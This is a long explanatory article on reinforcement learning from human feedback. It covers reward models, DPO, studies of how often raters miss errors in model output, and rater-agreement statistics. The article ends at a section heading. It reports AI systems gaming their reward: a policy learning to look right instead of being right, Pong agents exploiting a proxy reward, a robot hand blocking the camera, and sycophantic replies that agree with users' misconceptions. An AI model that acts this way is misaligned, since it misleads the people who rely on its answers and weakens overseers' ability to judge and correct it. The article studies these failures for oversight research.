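# Reward hacking and the limits of human feedback in RLHF

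## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid raters look at two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the main way developers finetune large language models before release. It lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained this way.

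The method began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour looked better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took people less than an hour to make. Writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand is hard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then produced InstructGPT by applying the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3, across the wide range of requests that customers send to a text model.

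Training on human comparisons depends on raters being able to tell a better answer from a worse one. In a June 2024 post, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, OpenAI argued that this gets harder as models improve, because their remaining mistakes become subtler. If that is right, a model could learn to produce answers that look correct to raters but are wrong.

### From sampled answers to a trained model

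Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors, after which it could follow instructions to some extent. RLHF itself starts with this model writing several answers to one prompt. The answers differ because a language model picks each word partly at random.

Raters then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one preference comparison, a record that a person judged one of the two to be better. A ranking of four answers therefore gives six comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

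The reward model learns from these records. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from the results of pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, a prediction that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over many comparisons small. Only the difference between scores matters, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Christiano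 and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how likely each player is to win.

They also allowed for human mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. As a result, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer can never exceed 95%, however far apart the scores. This accounts for random errors, which fall equally on both answers, but not for systematic ones. If raters tend to favour the answer with tidier formatting, the reward model cannot distinguish that habit from a real preference for the answer's content.

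The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process often ends in nonsense text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

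score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The average of that logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If the policy gives an answer a probability of 20% where the starting model gave it 5%, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β at 0.5, 0.69 is subtracted from the answer's score. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model is most likely to be accurate.

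*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. Each answer's probability under the ideal policy is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, the one-point lead of A over B in the example above multiplies the odds of A against B by about 7.4. The odds increase by the same factor whether A scored higher because it was right or because of a fault in the reward model.

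Direct preference optimisation rearranges that solution to use β times the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training as the answer's score. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to train the policy on the same recorded comparisons. Because there is no separate reward model, a rater's mistake affects the policy directly.

### Why raters compare answers

RLHF is useful only if judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that this is true for "many tasks". For example, a person who cannot do a backflip can recognise one. They note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking the answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. Asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, since following an explanation is usually easier than coming up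 with one.

Even if judging work is easier than producing it, judging may still be too hard for the person doing it. Leike and colleagues expected this problem and proposed using models trained earlier to help people evaluate later ones. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided.

Raters are asked which answer is better, rather than for a mark out of ten, for the sake of consistency. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also made learning easier in their simulated robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

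Comparisons discard information. They do not record how much better the winner was, and Casper and colleagues give an example in which the less valuable type of answer wins more often. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though the rater values B at 4 on average. A second loss matters more when the concern is missed errors. One of two wrong answers can still win, and the record does not show that both were wrong.

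### The "/safedir" example

OpenAI's post includes a programming task that shows how a mistake can hide in plain view. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies inside a folder named "/safedir". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the research paper behind the post, took the task from earlier work by Perry and colleagues on the security of code that people write with AI assistants. Reduced to its essentials, ChatGPT's answer works like this:

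```python
# Answer A
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    # Define the safe directory
    safe_directory = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    # Work out the full path of the requested file
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    # Refuse anything outside the safe directory
    if not full_path.startswith(safe_directory):
        raise PermissionError("Only files in /safedir are allowed.")
    return open(full_path)
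```

The fault is in `startswith()`, which compares text character by character and pays no attention to where a folder's name ends. The path "/safedir_other/keys.txt" begins with the characters "/safedir", so the function opens a file in a different folder. A symbolic link, a file that merely points to another file, gets through as well if it sits inside "/safedir" and points outside. Now put a second answer beside it, one that closes both holes and is less pleasant to read:

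```python
# Answer B
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    b = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    t = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([b, t]) != b:
        raise PermissionError(t)
    return open(t)
```

`realpath()` follows links to the file they point to, and `commonpath()` compares two paths folder by folder. "/safedir" and "/safedir_other/keys.txt" share only the root folder, so the code in answer B rejects the request.

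| Requested file | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | opens | opens |
| /etc/passwd | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir_other/keys.txt | **opens** | refuses |
| /safedir/link, pointing to /etc/passwd | **opens** | refuses |

A hurried rater sees that answer A has comments explaining each step, variable names in plain English and a helpful error message. Answer B has single-letter variable names, no comments and a function that many Python programmers rarely use. If the rater runs the code, the obvious tests give the same results for both answers. So does the test in the third row of the table, a well-known trick that uses ".." to get out of the permitted folder, and a rater who thinks to try it becomes more confident in answer A. Seeing no difference in correctness, the rater chooses the more readable answer, and the preference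 comparison records A as better.

### True reward, human approval and proxy reward

This example involves three quantities. The true reward is what the developer wants, whether or not anyone can see it. Here, the developer wants a function that confines access to "/safedir". Human approval is whether a person judges the answer to be good, given the time and knowledge available. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, which in RLHF is usually the reward model's output. Answer B has the higher true reward but answer A has the higher approval, so a reward model that has learned well from such comparisons will also give A the higher score.

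In that case the reward model has predicted human approval accurately, and the gap is between approval and true reward. The proxy can also differ from approval even when the comparisons contain no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tested training with a program that answered every comparison according to the game's real score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent had learned to play, the reward model captured only part of what made for good play. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

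Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. The Pong agents did this, and so would a policy that learned to write more answers like A. The definition covers only behaviour, so it does not require an intention to deceive. Overoptimisation means training so far against a proxy reward that the true reward begins to fall.

The remedy depends on whether the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments or the raters themselves judge wrongly. New comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct the reward model's mispredictions, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training prevented the agent from exploiting them. But if hurried raters wrongly prefer answer A, more comparisons from them would only reinforce its higher score. OpenAI's argument concerns this second problem.

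Approval and true reward often rise together. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT models also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, in 21% of cases against 41% for GPT-3. But raters identified these inventions, so both figures leave out any that they overlooked. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, so people will probably miss the same flaws in the test that they missed when giving feedback for training.

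### OpenAI's claim and its links

OpenAI argues in its post that as ChatGPT gets better at reasoning, it becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle. Raters, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, then find these mistakes hard to spot, which makes the comparison task much harder. OpenAI calls this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF" and warns that aligning models may become increasingly difficult as they come to know more than any person who could give feedback.

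McAleese and colleagues are more guarded. They predict that models "will soon reach the point" where even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess them, and they describe a danger only if human judgement has systematic flaws and training optimises strongly against them. Both texts also introduce CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in code, and the post gives the difficulty of evaluation as the reason for building it. The post contains no measurements of how subtle errors are, or how often raters miss them, across successive models.

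The whole argument is a chain of five claims, each of which could fail while the others hold:

1. As models improve, the errors that remain in their answers are harder to see.
2. Raters therefore miss a larger share of them. In other words the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right, goes up.
3. The misses make preference comparisons less reliable, and more of them favour a wrong answer over a right one.
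4. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives high scores to some kinds of wrong answer.
5. The policy finds those kinds of answer and produces more of them, so that it learns to look right instead of being right.

The post states the first three more or less outright. The other two would turn a data problem into reward hacking, and the closest either text comes to them is the paper's warning about optimising against systematic flaws.

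Better models make fewer mistakes, so raters can miss a larger share of them and still accept fewer wrong answers. In an invented example, an older model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and raters accept 30% of those, or six wrong answers. A newer model gets five in 100 wrong and raters accept 60% of those, or three. The number of accepted errors has halved even though the false positive rate has doubled. The comparisons may then be more trustworthy overall, but they give worse guidance on the remaining errors, which further training would need to remove. OpenAI's claim can be true in this narrower sense even if each new model is more accurate than the last.

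Which errors raters miss also matters. If they overlook mistakes in polished and unpolished answers alike, their comparisons get noisier and the reward model needs more data. If they overlook mistakes mainly in polished answers, as with "/safedir", the reward model learns to reward polish, and a policy can always add more of it.

### Fixable and fundamental limits

Whether OpenAI's use of "fundamental" is justified depends on what the word means. Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems with RLHF and sorted them into two groups.

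A problem is tractable if developers could solve it by doing RLHF better. It is fundamental if they could fully overcome it only with a method that is no longer RLHF, although better practice may still ease it. The survey describes this distinction as soft.

Mistakes that raters make because they are hurried, tired or careless count as tractable, as do mistakes they make because they cannot see enough. In one case, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it. Adding a second camera angle could address this problem within RLHF.

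The problems they class as fundamental include tasks so difficult that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. They also include the possibility of misleading people, since the reward model learns from approval and training therefore rewards whatever wins approval, including a confident tone in a wrong answer. The third is the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, which is less clearly fundamental because a check that is possible in principle may be one no developer will pay for thousands of times.

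By this standard the "/safedir" error is fixable, because a rater with security training would probably catch it, as would anyone who tried a folder with a similar name. The error shows how a wrong answer can win a comparison, but it doesn't show that some errors will escape every available rater. That stronger claim needs evidence from experts with ample time. OpenAI's own remedy still relies on people to judge answers and doesn't change the rest of the procedure, so in the survey's terms it could ease a fundamental limit but not remove it.

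### Automatic tests and AI judges

Human comparisons are one of several possible sources of reward. Where a program can check the result, developers can score answers by running tests. A test that requests "/safedir_other/keys.txt" would fail answer A every time, but someone has to think of that test first.

A model can also replace the human rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an already trained model supplies the preferences. Rafailov and colleagues mention a form in which people write only a rubric, which a language model applies to produce comparisons on traits such as harmlessness. In 2024, OpenAI was planning to keep human raters but show them a model's critique while they made their comparisons.

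The post was about the GPT-4 series, and the balance between these sources may be quite different for a model trained in 2026. The argument about missed errors applies to such a model to the extent that its reward still comes from human comparisons or from an AI judge trained on them.

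## How often people miss errors in model output

OpenAI's argument starts with the claims that errors become harder to see as models improve and that raters therefore miss a larger share of them. To test either claim, researchers need to know which answers are correct without the raters knowing. They can plant flaws, use questions with an answer key, or have experts check a sample first.

OpenAI claims that people miss more errors as models improve. Proving this would take evidence that the same raters miss a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's, not just that they miss many errors. Most experiments instead make the questions harder or the wording more persuasive. They show when people miss errors and roughly how often, but not whether better models make this worse.

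### Three causes of missed errors

Raters may miss an error because they lack time, lack knowledge, or trust an answer for its presentation. Any of these could explain why someone prefers the unsafe function in the "/safedir" example. A hurried rater runs out of time before trying a folder with a similar name. A rater who doesn't know that `startswith()` ignores where a folder's name ends has no reason to try one, even with plenty of time. A rater with enough time and knowledge may still stop checking after reading tidy comments and a helpful error message.

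Raters can miss errors because of hurry, missing knowledge or misleading presentation, and each cause has a different remedy. A developer can fix hurry by paying for more rater time. Missing knowledge calls for expert raters, reference material or a critic model that points out flaws. Presentation is the cause that RLHF itself can make worse, if raters reward confidence or polish. OpenAI has warned about models that know more than any person, which is a knowledge problem that more time would do little to help.

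Few experiments isolate one cause, but several remove one and show how many errors people still miss.

### Flaws planted in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked raters to find faults, with no time limit, in short summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and news reports. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), or perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 words.

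For each question, one rater wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded the flaw. A language model wrote a third summary. Other raters, who had not seen the text before, each received one summary and listed every fault they could find. Their instructions told them to spend long enough to cover all possible criticisms in at least 90% of cases, but to read only as much of the text as they needed, which left room for skimming.

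The person who had planted the flaw then checked whether it was on the list. Unaided raters had found it 27% of the time. Raters who saw eight model-written criticisms found it 45% of the time and took hardly any longer. Both figures have a standard error of five percentage points.

The critic also helped raters find faults in summaries without planted flaws. Across all three kinds of summary, raters with a critic listed about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without the critic, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of seven. The largest increases were in minor faults and omissions, but raters also found a greater number of serious faults and inaccuracies. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms of them valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not, which suggests that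 raters were not simply copying bad criticisms from the model.

The 27% figure implies that unaided raters missed 73% of planted flaws. That miss rate is not quite a false positive rate, because a rater who overlooked the planted flaw could still have found another fault and marked the summary down. It also doesn't show how often a flawed summary would win a preference comparison. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison-based task, but found it harder to work with and chose fault-finding instead.

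Even so, lack of time and lack of expertise do not easily explain misses on this scale, because the raters could take as long as they liked and had the source text in front of them. The remaining explanations are how skillfully the flaw was hidden and how much effort the raters chose to spend. Deliberately hidden flaws are hard to find, but raters also miss errors that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues later found such errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked flawless.

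### Checking an answer without knowing it

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) examines what happens as questions get harder. The team tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text tasks such as reordering an agenda. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based partly on a survey of ordinary people, which gave the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" scores 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97.

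In a second survey, people recruited through the online platform Prolific, mostly non-experts, marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. Participants typically accepted wrong answers as right in 10% to 40% of cases, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. Zhou and colleagues describe the figure as how often, among outputs that attempt an answer, the output is wrong but people believe it is correct. If that means a share of all attempts, including the right ones, then people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than Engadget's range indicates.

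They also looked for a safe range of difficulty, in which people accept so few wrong answers that they could rely on their own checking. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. In geography, science and the text tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers even on the easiest questions.

The exceptions fit RLHF's assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Few people can unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can compare its letters with those of "acknowledgements". However, checking an answer about the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto takes the same knowledge as giving one. Lack of knowledge therefore probably caused many of the misses, although the survey did not test this by giving some participants reference material.

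Participants could tell which questions were hard, and the models got more of those wrong, yet participants did not reject answers to hard questions more often. When people cannot check an answer, the difficulty of the question is a good reason to doubt the answer. The result suggests that RLHF raters will not automatically be more cautious with harder prompts.

### Answers written to persuade

People might accept a wrong answer because they don't know the right one, or because the answer is persuasive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared convincing falsehoods with corrections. Each test began with a user stating a misconception and asking for comment. The sycophantic reply agreed with the user, telling them what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy.

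The team collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a published set of test questions and a podcast on health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. They sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, considered each one to be true. "Climate change is a hoax" is at the easiest level. The claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational is at the hardest level, and it is false because the square root of two multiplied by itself is two.

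The team prompted the model to write false replies that would deceive people in subtle, hard-to-detect ways. They then generated 4,096 versions of each false reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The experiment therefore tests how people handle replies designed to mislead them, which is a harder test than ordinary mistakes would be.

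Five crowd workers compared each pair of replies, a correction and a falsehood, and had to choose the better one without checking facts elsewhere. This gave 1,330 comparisons. They usually preferred the correction, but chose it less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Similarly, the reward model used to train Claude 2 usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but at the hardest level it chose the falsehood 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model chose the falsehood in 95% of all cases.

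Some of the apparent failures at the hardest level may be reasonable judgements. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the claims they used as misconceptions may be true. Because they sorted claims by how plausible Claude 2 found them, true claims would tend to end up at the hardest level. That level includes statements such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a well-informed person could defend. The crowd workers also had no reference material, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from that of missing knowledge.

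People's preference for answers that agree with them is weaker in ordinary training data, where nobody instructed the model to deceive. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more polite. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the role of agreement in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

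### How confident wording hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation, because it changed the tone of answers without asking for any change in accuracy. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language.

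One group of crowd workers marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and another group rated its overall quality. Changing a model's tone can also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and used these verdicts as the standard. They acknowledge that the verdicts are not entirely unbiased.

The crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowd workers even reported a higher rate of factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors.

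In this experiment, confident language hid factual errors from the crowd workers, but complex language did not. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, while the crowd workers' estimates barely changed.

An earlier part of the same work suggests one reason. Crowd workers judged some answers that had been paired with the wrong prompt. The pairing could not affect whether an answer's facts were true, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy separately, but the workers marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge the details. If so, people would also be more likely to miss errors in an answer that reads well, because it makes a good first impression.

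More assertive answers also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may sound more confident. Factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about accuracy, even from the errors that people noticed.

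### Experts with time and references

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts, and many could not look anything up. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave experts much better conditions while building a set of test problems with known errors. Their medical set has 319 multiple-choice exam questions selected to be difficult for a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The model got 64 right and 255 wrong by the official answer key.

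A medical resident and a second clinician, drawn from a pool of mostly British general practitioners, reviewed every question. They could see GPT-4's answer, with its comments on each option, and could search the web, though the team had chosen questions whose answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, far longer than a developer could spend on each of thousands of comparisons.

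The resident gave the same answer as GPT-4 on about 63% of the 319 questions, and the second clinician did so on about 54%. Since only 64 of the model's answers were right, the resident must have agreed with at least 137 of the 255 wrong ones (54%), and the second clinician with at least 108 (42%).

Some answers in the key may be wrong. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues list possible reasons, including a faulty key and differences between British and American practice. In the extreme case, where GPT-4 was right on all 97, the minimum shares would fall to 25% and 7%. The questions are also unusually hard by design, so these figures don't measure how often doctors miss errors in everyday medical answers. They do show that a trained person can be unable to tell a good medical answer from a bad one, even with half an hour and a web search.

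The clinicians' expectations of the model may have affected how often they missed its errors. For the last 170 questions, the team told them that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. The resident agreed with GPT-4 on 58% of those questions, compared with 69% of the earlier ones, and agreement with the answer key was higher by a similar amount. The second group of clinicians showed no change. The team did not assign the warning at random, so other differences between the questions could explain the resident's improvement. If warnings do help people catch errors, a better reputation for the model could lead them to miss more. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop checking once AI is right often enough.

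Programmers did much better with code. Recchia and colleagues used 650 competition problems. Half came with a correct program written by a person, and half with a program into which GPT-4 had introduced a subtle bug. Tests confirmed that each bug was real, and the team kept only the bugs that GPT-4 failed to detect. Two programmers judged each program, and if they considered it faulty, they had to supply an input on which it would fail.

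Both programmers reached the expected verdict on all but 32 problems. Even if all 32 involved a faulty program, both would still have recognised about 90% of the faulty programs. Competition problems state exactly what a program must do, and being asked for a failing input gave the programmers a reason to look beyond how the code read. Medical questions offer no such test, so the difference between the two results suggests that an expert's success depends heavily on whether the task provides a way to check. However, the bugs came from a 2023 model, and the programs were competition exercises, not large pieces of software.

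Close reading does not fully make up for the lack of a test. In another part of the work, two medical reviewers went sentence by sentence through arguments about surgery written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between them they objected to 1,077 sentences, but in 479 of those cases only one of them objected. Presumably the other reviewer missed an error in some of these cases, and the objection was a false alarm in others.

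There is less evidence on experts and newer systems. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. They also rarely revised their own ratings, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI's verdict was wrong and 17% where it was right. This matters for RLHF because the reward model learns only from the recorded rating, so an error that a rater notices but does not mark down has the same effect as one the rater missed.

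The most difficult questions may have no answer key. *UQ* (2025) tested leading models on questions that nobody had yet solved. An automated checker filtered the models' answers, and then experts or the people who had posed the questions reviewed some of those that passed. In the hardest group, the reviewers examined three of the four answers the checker had approved and found all three wrong. Such reviews can reveal errors that the checker missed, but an answer with an error too subtle for the reviewers to notice would be recorded as correct, because their verdict is the only standard.

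### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to see

Only Saunders et al. and Zhou et al. compared weaker models with stronger ones in a way that bears on OpenAI's claim. The other studies varied the question, the wording or the conditions under which people checked the output.

| Test | Who looked for errors | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, planted flaws | Raters with no time limit | Help from a critic |
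| Saunders and colleagues, model comparison | Raters and critics | **Model capability** |
| Zhou and colleagues, model comparison | Automatic scoring | **Model capability** and fine-tuning |
| Zhou and colleagues, survey | Mostly non-experts | Difficulty of the question |
| Sharma and colleagues | Crowd workers, no fact-checking | Difficulty of the misconception |
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowd workers | Tone and complexity |
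| Recchia and colleagues, medicine | Clinicians with web access | Warning about the model's accuracy |

Harder questions are an imperfect stand-in for stronger models. A stronger model will be given harder tasks, and its remaining errors will probably be concentrated in those tasks. But it may also explain its work more clearly, which could make the errors easier to find. Researchers cannot tell which effect is larger from an experiment that varies only difficulty.

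In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models, early models often produced something that was not an answer at all, which anyone can see. Models with more fine-tuning, including training on human feedback, nearly always attempted an answer, and by GPT-4 failures to answer had almost disappeared. Plausible errors replaced these obvious failures, so the models with more fine-tuning gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

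Suppose an old model fails on 40 questions in 100, giving 30 obvious non-answers and ten plausible errors. If people reject all the non-answers but accept 30% of the plausible errors, they accept three failures. A new model fails on only 20 questions, but all 20 failures are plausible errors. If people again accept 30% of them, they accept six. The new model fails half as often and people are no worse at judging plausible errors, yet they accept twice as many failures.

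Replacing non-answers in this way could produce the effect OpenAI describes even if no single error became more subtle. This shift may have mostly ended, though, since a model that already answers almost everything has few non-answers left to replace. Zhou and colleagues report their survey of human checkers by difficulty, not by model, so it does not show whether people accepted GPT-4's errors more readily than those of its predecessors. The newest models they tested date from 2023, and they note that models with tools or more sophisticated reasoning may behave differently.

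Saunders and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared summaries from five models of different capability. Raters found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of summaries from the weakest models and in more than 30% of those from the strongest. The stronger models may have made fewer mistakes, less visible ones, or both.

The team looked only at summaries in which raters had found a fault. Models of each size then wrote criticisms of these summaries, and raters judged whether the criticisms were helpful. The stronger the model that had written a summary, the harder it was for the critic models to write a helpful criticism of it. Since every summary had a known fault, this result cannot be explained by stronger models writing fewer faulty summaries.

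This supports the claim that better models' errors are harder to see, but it applies to critics. The comparison does not measure what share of the faults people missed. It also leaves out every summary whose faults the raters overlooked, and those are the faults that most concern OpenAI. All five models had learned by imitating human examples, not through RLHF, so the added difficulty came with capability alone. Testing whether RLHF adds to it would require comparing raters' accuracy before and after that training.

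In this experiment, larger models gave helpful criticism of their own summaries more often than smaller models did, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to criticise. If that trend continued, a developer could give raters a critic as capable as the model they were judging, and the critic's help would improve as the model did.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider this trend fundamental. It was less clear on artificial tasks such as arithmetic and alphabetical sorting, and they did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the model and the critic. They also compared how well models could recognise a poor answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. A larger model could still classify a summary as flawed without being able to show a rater the flaw.

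## What preference datasets show about rater agreement

Most preference datasets record which answer each rater chose but, unlike the experiments described so far, don't include known correct answers. Developers can report agreement, meaning how often two raters make the same judgment about the same pair. OpenAI's argument implies that comparisons become less reliable as models improve, so falling agreement seems the natural sign to look for in real training data.

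### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is a simple percentage, but part of it comes from luck. Two raters who toss coins to choose between answers will agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave each verdict as often as they actually do, but assigned the verdicts to items at random. If both raters choose the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 73% of pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

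The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose 15 of 100 answers contain a flaw, and two raters each flag five of the flawed ones.

| Answers the raters flag | Raw agreement | Kappa | Flaws found by at least one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five different answers each | 90% | −0.05 | 10 of 15 |
| The same five answers | 100% | 1.00 | 5 of 15 |

Each rater misses ten flaws in both cases. The raters who agree perfectly find fewer flaws between them, and nothing in their records shows the developer that ten remain. Likewise, if two hurried raters both prefer the unsafe function in the "/safedir" example, they agree completely and are both wrong. Kappa cannot correct for this, because the formula uses only the raters' verdicts.

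*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should apply a user's remembered preferences, includes a case where high agreement means little. On one question about the test items, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. But each gave almost every item the same verdict, so they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance, and kappa was −0.010.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. On a rating scale, it can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

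### Published agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured rater agreement on several kinds of summary pairs. Two researchers agreed least when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning, and more when one came from an earlier model and the other from a person. When they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95%.

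Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data. These raters agreed with each other slightly less often than a separate group of unscreened raters who produced none of the data.

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often crowd workers and Anthropic's own researchers made the same choice on about 320 comparisons. Agreement was lower than in the two OpenAI projects. Bai and colleagues had chosen crowd workers for the quality of their writing and conversation, and had not removed those who disagreed with the researchers.

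Among newer datasets, *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement on 300 samples among people and among language models.

| Dataset | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, easiest pairs | About 80% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, hardest pairs | About 65% |
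| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training raters | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters outside training | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowd worker | About 63% |
| *TaP* | Two people | Nearly 80% |
| *TaP* | Two language models | Over 90% |

These rates do not form a trend, because the tasks differ and developers chose raters and pairs in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with them often enough during a paid trial, which raises agreement but also favours raters who overlook whatever the researchers overlook. The high figure for language models is similarly poor evidence that their verdicts are right, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

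### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

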